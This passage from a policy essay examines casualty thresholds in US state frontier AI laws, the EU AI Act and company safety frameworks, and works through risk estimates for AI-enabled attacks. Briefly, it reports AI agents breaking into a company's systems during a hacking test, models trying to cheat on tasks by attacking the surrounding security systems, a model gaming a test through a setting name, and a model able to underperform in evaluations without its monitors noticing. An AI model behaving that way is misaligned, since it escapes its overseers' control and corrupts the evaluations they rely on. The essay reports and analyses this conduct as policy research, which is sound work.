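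**Five hundred deaths over a year** A criminal gang uses an unsupervised AI agent to break into hospital computers and demand ransoms. Over twelve months, the attacks disrupt 200 hospitals and 500 patients die, with no more than five deaths at any one hospital. The cause is again on the list of causes, and the toll is ten times the threshold. Whether the case qualifies depends on whether the attacks count as a "single incident", a term that neither New York nor Illinois defines.

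If the agent entered every hospital through one flaw in software they all used, a state attorney general could reasonably call the whole campaign one incident. If it found a different way into each hospital, the developer could count 200 incidents, each far too small to meet the threshold. SB 1047 avoided part of this problem by referring to a "series of cyberattacks". Deaths with no common event, such as the chatbot suicides Schmidt mentioned, fall outside the definition however many there are.

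The laws exclude risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A terrorist could kill 5,000 people with a biological weapon built with help from a model that gave him only facts already in textbooks and journals. If the model repeated a published method nearly word for word, the exclusion applies and the deaths don't count toward the casualty threshold.

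The answer changes if the model combined forty papers, found the mistake in the terrorist's procedure and told him what to try next, because no library offers that help in a similar form. The exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't protect the developer of an agent that ordered the materials or operated the laboratory equipment. A developer also can't point to a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer, because that chatbot runs on a foundation model too.

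This exclusion is only a rough baseline, because it depends on whether the information existed elsewhere. For example, a trained virologist might take an afternoon to find a fact in an obscure journal, while a beginner would never find it. A model that gives the beginner that fact adds considerable danger, but its developer could reasonably argue that the exclusion applies. An early draft of SB 1047 came closer to testing for uplift. It covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

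### Who the laws cover

The laws cover companies based on the computation used to train their models, not on the casualty number. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those for any later fine-tuning by the developer. The laws define a foundation model as one that learned from a broad set of data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it becomes a "large frontier developer" and takes on most of the duties.

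Three invented companies show how little this has to do with deaths:

| Company | Training compute | Yearly revenue | What its model could do | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | Help kill a million people | Light |
| Established company | 9 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | Help kill a million people | None |
| Established company | 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | Nothing dangerous | Full |

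These triggers are attractive because an accountant and an engineer can check them before anyone tests the model. They work like the tonnage limits for chemical sites, except that nobody knows how much harm to expect from a given amount of training compute.

A specialised tool for designing viruses could fall outside *California SB 53* (2025) for either of two reasons. It may not be a foundation model if its makers trained it only on genetic data, and it would probably need far less computation than a general chatbot. The law acknowledges part of this problem in its findings, which accept that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and need further legislation.

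Another gap is models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The RAISE Act as passed covered these models if the process cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended act has no such clause.

The revenue test exists to protect young companies. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and by September the threshold had risen to $500 million. People in New York had the same argument about a bill with no revenue test. The blog post *RTFB* dismissed warnings about 9,000 startups, arguing that the bill would not have required any of them to do anything.

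Placing fewer requirements on small companies is a sensible way to limit paperwork, but it conflicts with Shavell's argument about companies that cannot pay for the harm they do. That argument implies that a start-up with a dangerous model needs more supervision than a rich company with the same model, but these laws supervise the start-up less.

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, describes a yearly review in which the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of both kinds of developer. The review does not cover the 50-casualty threshold.

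### What covered companies must do

The casualty number determines which dangers a company already covered by the law has to look for. The state sets the figure at 50, and the company works out which of a model's abilities could cause that many casualties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company decides whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights from theft. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

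Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so the laws also cover internal use. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires developers to send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

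Smaller frontier developers have much less to do. In New York and Illinois they must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

None of this stops a company from releasing a model it believes could contribute to more than 50 deaths. SB 1047 would have barred the use of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm and required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down. The RAISE Act as passed contained a similar ban on deployment, but New York removed it when it amended the act. Illinois never adopted such a ban. The closest remaining restriction is a penalty for companies that violate their own frameworks, so a company can be fined for releasing such a model only if it had promised not to.

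### Incidents, penalties and audits

New York and Illinois require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the number 50 matters directly to only one of them:

| Incident | Harm needed before the developer must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission | One death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Apparently, harm above the casualty or damage figure |
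| The developer loses control of a model | One death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

These rules apply at a much lower level of harm than the main definition. If the agent in the hospital case had escaped from its developer's control, the first death would have triggered a report. A developer normally has 72 hours to report in New York and Illinois, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California normally allows 15 days. The sponsors of New York's law stressed this difference in the State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

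The list mostly omits near misses, however. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, this part of the law would not require the developer to tell the state. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that lawmakers narrowed certain kinds of incident in SB 53 to those that "actually result in harm". This concession seriously limits what regulators can learn from near misses.

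The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002 per cent of that revenue. The RAISE Act as passed allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The penalties punish a failure to publish, report or follow the framework. They are not compensation for deaths, and victims can still sue under ordinary law. In New York and Illinois, the penalties apply only to large developers, so a small developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing this fine.

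Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. Illinois went further and required a yearly independent audit from 2028, when its framework duty also begins. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company and must have access to unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements, but does not have to judge separately whether the model could contribute to 50 deaths.

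Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have used a casualty number for the opposite purpose, to shield developers from liability. As introduced, it covered "critical harms", meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, follow the protocol, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer that met these conditions could therefore have owed damages for an attack that seriously injured 99 people but nothing for one that seriously injured 100.

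### How 100 became 50

SB 1047 did not set a casualty number. When Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, he objected mainly to its triggers, the criteria that determined which models it covered. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The expert report he then commissioned, published in June 2025, also discussed triggers and advised lawmakers not to rely on compute alone.

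In New York, an early State Senate print of the RAISE Act set the threshold for critical harm at "one hundred or more" people. SB 53's threshold was similar in July 2025, at more than 100. By September, lawmakers had lowered it to more than 50, which widened the range of disasters that a company had to consider. They otherwise weakened the bill by raising the revenue test fivefold, adding exemptions and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

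I doubt that the change mattered much in practice. No test of an AI model can show whether it might contribute to 60 deaths or to 110, and a company that worries about biological weapons will run the same experiments under either threshold. That may be why the number was so easy to change while the parties fought over revenue and fines.

New York's casualty threshold fell because of a political deal. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise kept some of New York's own provisions but took much of the rest from SB 53. The same amendment introduced the revenue test and the lower penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.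 Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Its act goes straight from the title to the definitions without explaining the figure. A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature uses the same wording.

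Legislatures have therefore copied the number from one another. Copying lets companies write one framework for several states, and it spares each legislature an argument it probably could not settle. It also repeats the mistakes, including the gap for cyberattacks that people direct. The casualty number changed through bargaining in California and New York, not through a calculation like the one behind the limit for airliners.

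### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would override state AI laws, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and one advocacy group called that "a generational mistake". Roll Call has described a bill with the same thresholds as the state laws: more than 50 deaths or injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, and $500 million in revenue.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in a text dated 22 July, would go further than Illinois on audits. Licensed independent organisations would assess how a "very large" developer monitors risk and whether its framework is adequate. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass an Illinois audit but should fail this one.

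The bill would also require reports of more near misses. A forum post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident, including unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control, require no harm. The post's author, who is not a lawyer, thinks loss of control would include any model that breaks out of its developer's sealed test environment. If that reading is right, federal officials would receive reports of failures that California chose to leave out.

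### The European Union's alternative

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the most capable general-purpose models on the basis of "systemic risk" rather than a number of casualties. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

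The Act also filters first by compute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American figure. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* lists this threshold beside the 10²⁶ in a US executive order, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The established company in the earlier table that trained its model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties in the three states but would have them in the EU.

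The European computation threshold is also more flexible. A company can argue that a model above it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. The state laws allow neither. Under the EU rules, the Commission could designate a virus-design tool that used little computation, provided the tool qualified as a general-purpose model.

The definition sets no casualty number and doesn't require a "single incident", so it can cover the 40 deaths in the station, the 500 in the hospitals, and a cyberattack directed by people. It doesn't separately exclude public information, but the risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a danger that a textbook creates equally well would hardly qualify. One death can be enough to make an event a "serious incident" for reporting purposes. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover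 or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

The law doesn't specify how much systemic risk is too much. The EU's code of practice, which appeared in July 2025 and which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives that task to the developers. Its chapter on safety names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each of them, the company works through these steps:

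1. It decides in advance what would make the risk acceptable. It normally does this by defining tiers of capability, with at least one tier that its model has not reached.
2. It tests the model and estimates which tier it is in.
3. It adds a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail.
4. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise it must reduce the risk first, for example by restricting or delaying the release.

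The last step is stricter than anything in the three state laws because it can stop a release. But how strict it is depends on criteria the company wrote. One developer might treat a model as unacceptable once it gives a beginner modest help with a known virus, and another only once it could help an expert design a new one. Officials can object that a company's criteria are too lenient, but they have no common figure to compare them with.

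*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes why such a figure is hard to supply. Ordinary safety standards call for an organisation to set its criteria before it analyses a risk, and the paper gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. But most existing AI standards date from before general-purpose models, and researchers lack a stable consensus on how to assess these models. A company that operates on both sides of the Atlantic therefore faces American state laws that specify a death toll without a probability, and EU rules that leave it to define an acceptable risk without giving a death toll. To comply with either, it has to decide which abilities its testers should look for.

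## From harm levels to capability limits in company safety policies

AI developers can't test a model for deaths, so they test it for abilities that might lead to them. OpenAI's policy shows each step of this conversion, starting with a definition of the harm the company wants to prevent and ending with scores on biology quizzes and hacking tests. None of the steps requires an estimate of how many people a particular model could kill.

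### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, gave the same figure for damage but described the number of people harmed only as "many individuals". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has suggested thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as one possible definition of a catastrophe.

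These figures are far above the 50 casualties and $1 billion in the state laws. An attack that killed 500 people could count as a catastrophe under California law without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The company says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. It covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which allows for the two documents to define catastrophic risk differently.

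OpenAI tracks an AI capability only if it could cause severe harm and meets several other conditions. The company must be able to describe a plausible route from the capability to that harm and build tests that closely follow the danger. The damage must be something people could not have done at the same cost and scale with tools from about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of capability qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself).

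Because a capability threshold requires a test, some dangers with very high possible death tolls have no threshold. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. OpenAI therefore has no capability threshold for nuclear weapons, the weapons that most obviously "can kill a million people". The company still trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear and radiological weapons, and it notes that an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment.

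### High and Critical

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each ability it tracks. A model at High could significantly increase an existing danger, while one at Critical could create a new kind of danger.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a beginner meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
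| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

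These definitions and their accompanying explanations mention a death toll only once. OpenAI explains its Critical level for biology by noting that a new agent as dangerous as those in the top US bioterrorism class could cause millions of deaths. This is the closest the company comes to the Schmidt formula, but the figure is a reason for having the level, not something testers measure. They have to find out whether the model could help an expert develop such an agent.

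A model that reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and strong protection against theft. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model itself taking harmful actions before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

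OpenAI gives no probability for either level. A model at the High level in biology would make attacks significantly more likely, but OpenAI doesn't say how likely they are now or how big an increase is significant. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so one reviewer could require them to stop 99% of attackers and another only 90%. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

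### How a level becomes a test score

OpenAI's testers need something more exact than "meaningful help". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes four tests for the High level in biology. Each has a cut-off based on how well human experts did:

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
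| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, so a low score might reflect refusals rather than an inability to answer. Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper estimate of a model's capability. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI treated it as High.

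In three of the tests, the cut-off is roughly the score needed to beat 80 per cent of experts. The virology figure comes from 36 specialists, whose average score was 22 per cent. A model that outscores most virologists on a virology test could probably teach a beginner something. But the beginner would still have to obtain materials and work with them successfully, and nothing in the card connects the cut-off to a number of deaths or the probability of an attack. Like the European tonnage limits for chlorine, the cut-off is reasonable but could easily have been set higher or lower.

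The tests for Critical measure the harm less directly. In them, a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, such as how well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells. The coronavirus experiments used versions of the viruses that couldn't reproduce. OpenAI called three of the four cut-offs difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four. On the coronavirus test, a version of Astra that OpenAI had trained not to refuse scored 0.45, against a cut-off of 0.75.

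Tests can also measure the wrong thing. In an older test, models had to decide which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some early versions of Astra inferred that only one would bind because the name of a setting in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI has retired that test.

### Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity

In July 2026, during a hacking test, AI agents running another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own evaluations then raised a separate concern about Astra, and on 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities.

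OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the delays and new controls that the two events led to. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involves tools. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation it covers.

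On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of attacks using known software flaws, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a web browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering any ideas. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

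An outside company, Irregular, obtained a less clear result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. This counts somewhat against a rating above High, because the definition calls for attacks on well-protected systems, though the two groups of testers may not have meant the same thing by "hardened". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a company more eager to release its model could have kept the rating at High on the basis of Irregular's results.

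OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with a programme for defenders to follow. For everyone else, the model refuses dangerous requests, and separate monitoring systems look for those that get through. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent for the previous model.

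The halt that came with the designation was more limited than the framework's wording suggests. OpenAI paused some training but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted its largest run on 28 August. The 2025 framework left the safeguards for Critical to be specified later, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, two weeks before the designation, that the rewrite was still in progress. Outsiders therefore had little except the company's own account to judge Astra's safeguards by.

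OpenAI also made most of the judgments, including defining the levels, choosing the tests and setting the cut-offs. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leadership made the decision, overseen by a board committee. Outside testers examined the model's abilities but had no vote. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported the disbandment of the team behind this work in July, while OpenAI says the team remains.

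OpenAI has since made release depend on more than a model's capability level. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release. OpenAI was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

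Other developers also sort models by ability. Anthropic, for example, judged that its Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, one of its levels for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2. Like OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic was assessing its own model.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by what a model can do, its estimated risk, its safeguards or how people use it. When Koessler and colleagues reviewed company safety policies that year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all chosen capability thresholds. No company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The closest was Google's 2018 promise to proceed with a risky application only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", with no explanation of how it would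 weigh them.

The reviewers found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster and paid little attention to how likely that was, though Anthropic was planning to take likelihood into account.

The policies resemble one another partly because the companies borrow from one another, as the state legislatures did. OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework helped inform its criteria for which dangers to track, and that its own reports on abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the companies reached the same conclusions independently.

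### The case for putting risk first

Koessler and colleagues want companies to decide how much risk they would accept before deciding which abilities are too dangerous. One advantage is consistency. A company that sets its biology and hacking limits separately may unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other. If it measures both risks in expected deaths, it can see the difference and move its safety staff to where they would do the most good.

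Writing the limit down in advance also makes it harder for a company to rationalise exceeding it. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable once it learns what the risk is. And because the limit applies to risk, a developer can meet it by whatever method works best, including one not yet invented.

The most serious objection is that AI risk estimates are unreliable, which the paper accepts. Another is that AI suppliers, like electricity suppliers, can't foresee every use of their product and shouldn't be held responsible for all of them. The paper replies that courts face the same problem and don't hold people liable for everything they help to cause. A regulator could likewise limit the rule to certain effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm and that no other company in the supply chain could have prevented.

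To counter the incentive to produce low estimates, a company could have one assessor estimate how much a model helps an attacker obtain materials and another estimate how much it helps with release, so that neither can easily steer the final answer. Companies already decide how to value a life and how cautious to be whenever they release a model, though they don't write those decisions down. This weakens the last objection, which is that people will never agree on either.

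Because of these objections, the paper would have companies use limits on risk mainly to help set capability thresholds, which takes three steps:

1. Choose the limit on risk.
2. Map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to the harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a one-in-10,000 chance a year of a biological attack that kills thousands. It estimates that 20 people a year would seriously try to use the model for such an attack. To stay within that limit without safeguards, the model could raise each person's chance of success by at most one in 200,000, which is one in 10,000 divided by 20. If safeguards stopped 19 of the 20, it could raise the remaining person's chance by up to one in 10,000. The company would therefore need safeguards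 once the model raised a person's chance by more than one in 200,000, and better safeguards once it raised that chance by more than one in 10,000.

The example also shows why the paper recommends using these limits to inform decisions rather than settle them. If 200 people tried instead of 20, both figures would be ten times too high. A company knows little about how many terrorists there are, and it would also have to work out which score on a virology test corresponds to a one-in-200,000 increase. Studies that measure uplift directly could help match scores to increases.

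A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a business calendar but could miss a weapon that takes several years to develop.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The limit in the example applies to marginal risk, the amount a model adds to an existing danger. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure to total risk when AI worsens a danger that already exists. They want companies to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It's unclear whether the baseline should be a world without AI, a world with the company's earlier models, or one that also includes competitors' models.

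The choice of baseline can change the result completely. Suppose an attacker's chance of killing thousands of people was one in 100,000 in 2021, and each later year's best model adds another one in 100,000. The tenth model adds ten in 100,000 compared with 2021, only one compared with the ninth model, and nothing compared with an equally capable model that a rival released the week before. Ten companies could each truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total rose from one to 11 in 100,000.

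OpenAI uses more than one of these baselines. To decide whether a model is High in biology, it compares the model's help to that of tools available in 2021, which prevents the slow drift in the example. For self-improvement, it uses its researchers' productivity in 2024. But when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from models that other companies have already released. A model can therefore be High by the 2021 baseline but need less protection because of a competitor's recent release.

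The framework has a specific clause for this. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it:

- finds that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk
- announces the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's

According to Fortune (2025), the clause meant OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its earlier policy, OpenAI had said it wouldn't release anything above "medium" risk.

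The clause makes some sense, because if anyone can already download a dangerous model, securing an equally dangerous one protects few people. But the last condition only requires OpenAI to do better than a company whose safeguards may be poor, and if every developer had a similar clause, the least careful one would set the baseline for the others. Koessler and colleagues warn of a worse version, in which companies count models that rivals haven't released yet, so each could be reckless because it expects the others to be.

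### How capability levels can mislead

A capability threshold can be too strict. A model that could help an expert create a new pathogen may add little danger if only 50 vetted scientists can use it, or if hospitals have a treatment ready. Koessler and colleagues point out that a policy based on the harm a capability could cause ignores such protections, so it may hold back a useful model for little gain in safety.

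A capability limit can also be too lax, and one reason is that tests can underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, since a user might find a better way to draw out an ability than the testers did. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A model might also hide what it can do. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing.

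Rating each ability separately can miss dangerous combinations. A forum post on the 2023 version, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, argued that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching the Critical level in any category. Risk also depends on the number of users. An ability that would rarely cause trouble among a thousand customers may do so regularly among a hundred million, even though the test score is the same.

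A model's abilities also differ from its behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a real company, ran on a model that OpenAI had not designated Critical. OpenAI later recreated the situation by giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Its previous public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56 per cent of the tests with its usual safeguards switched off, while Astra never tried. By this measure Astra was safer despite being more capable, although it could do far more damage if it misbehaved or if someone stole it.

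Companies still have good reasons to use capability levels, such as being able to test for them before release. Nuclear regulators did something similar when they replaced limits on deaths with limits on core damage, but they derived the new limits from a stated health objective.

Capability levels also spare a company some embarrassment. A developer that published a one-in-10,000 limit on its chance of killing thousands of people would get wide press coverage of the figure, and would probably face it in court if those deaths occurred. A threshold of "meaningful help to a beginner" commits the company to much less. It also leaves the company free to adjust its tests. OpenAI says it expects to change the methods and cut-offs for Critical biology as it learns more. Many of those changes will be honest improvements, but OpenAI could also double or halve the 31 per cent cut-off on its virology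 test without breaking any stated limit on the risk to human life.

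## Estimating whether an AI system could cause deaths on that scale

To estimate how many people an AI system could kill, analysts break the disaster into steps and put a number on each, as nuclear engineers do for reactor accidents. A simple model of AI misuse has four inputs:

- how many people a year would seriously try to cause a disaster with the system's help
- each person's chance of success without it
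- the uplift, expressed here as the number by which the system multiplies that chance
- the spread of death tolls among the attacks that succeed

The first three give the number of successful attacks that the system adds:

extra attacks per year = people who try × chance without AI × (uplift − 1)

Subtracting 1 leaves out the attacks that would have succeeded anyway. The spread of death tolls then determines what share of the extra attacks would kill more than a million people.

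### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50 people a year would try to kill more than 50 people, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The system triples that chance, so it adds 50 × 1/10,000 × 2 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If one in 20,000 successful attacks kills more than a million people, the system adds a one-in-2-million chance each year of such an attack.

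Each row below the first changes one input and leaves the others alone:

| Change | Extra chance per year of more than 50 deaths | Extra chance per year of more than a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 million |
| 500 people try instead of 50 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Chance without AI is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200,000 |
| AI multiplies the chance by 1.5 instead of 3 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 8 million |
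| One successful attack in 141 kills more than a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 14,000 |

A developer's tests mainly measure the uplift. The number of attackers matters just as much, but no test of the model can measure it. Even small errors in the uplift can change the extra risk by a larger proportion. If the uplift is 1.5 instead of 3, the extra risk is only a quarter as large, because the system adds half of the original chance instead of twice that chance.

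### How the answer depends on the tail

The largest change in the last column comes from the tail of the distribution of death tolls, meaning the rare events that kill the most people. The figure of 20,000 comes from assuming that the chance of an event killing more than x people falls as 1/x, so ten times the deaths is a tenth as likely. The figure of 141 comes from assuming that the chance falls as one over the square root of x, so a hundred times the deaths is a tenth as likely.

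| Deaths | Share of events above 50 deaths that exceed this toll, falling as 1/x | The same share, falling as 1/√x |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 3 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 141 |

Records of small disasters would do little to show which rule is right. Among ten attacks that each killed more than 50 people, the 1/x rule predicts one with more than 500 deaths and the square-root rule predicts three. Either result could easily happen by chance under the other rule. Yet the two rules differ by a factor of 141 on the chance that such an attack kills more than a million people. AI misuse has not caused even ten attacks that killed more than 50 people each, so there is no such record to use.

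The average toll also depends on the tail. If no event can kill more than the world's eight billion people, the average successful attack kills about 1,000 people under the 1/x rule and about 1.3 million under the square-root rule. Disasters that kill more than a million people account for about half of the average under the 1/x rule and more than 99 per cent under the square-root rule.

On an F-N curve, the 1/x rule has the same slope as the usual extension of Britain's limit for industrial sites. Under that rule, a system that just met the limit at 50 deaths would also just meet it at a million. Under the square-root rule, it would exceed the limit at a million deaths by a factor of 141.

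The chance of an extremely high death toll depends on the kind of attack, because an infection can keep spreading while a poison gas thins out. Suppose one successful attack in 100 starts an epidemic, and half of those epidemics kill more than a million people. Then at least one successful attack in 200 kills more than a million people, however rarely other attacks kill that many. For a threshold this high, an analyst should focus mostly on the few kinds of attack that can spread.

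### A model of epidemics started by individuals

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the inputs from evidence. His model, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers one danger: a person or very small group who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It has six inputs because he split some of the steps:

1. the number of people, in three groups according to their training
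2. the share who could do the laboratory work
3. the share of those who could also obtain what they needed without being caught
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
6. the number of deaths if it does

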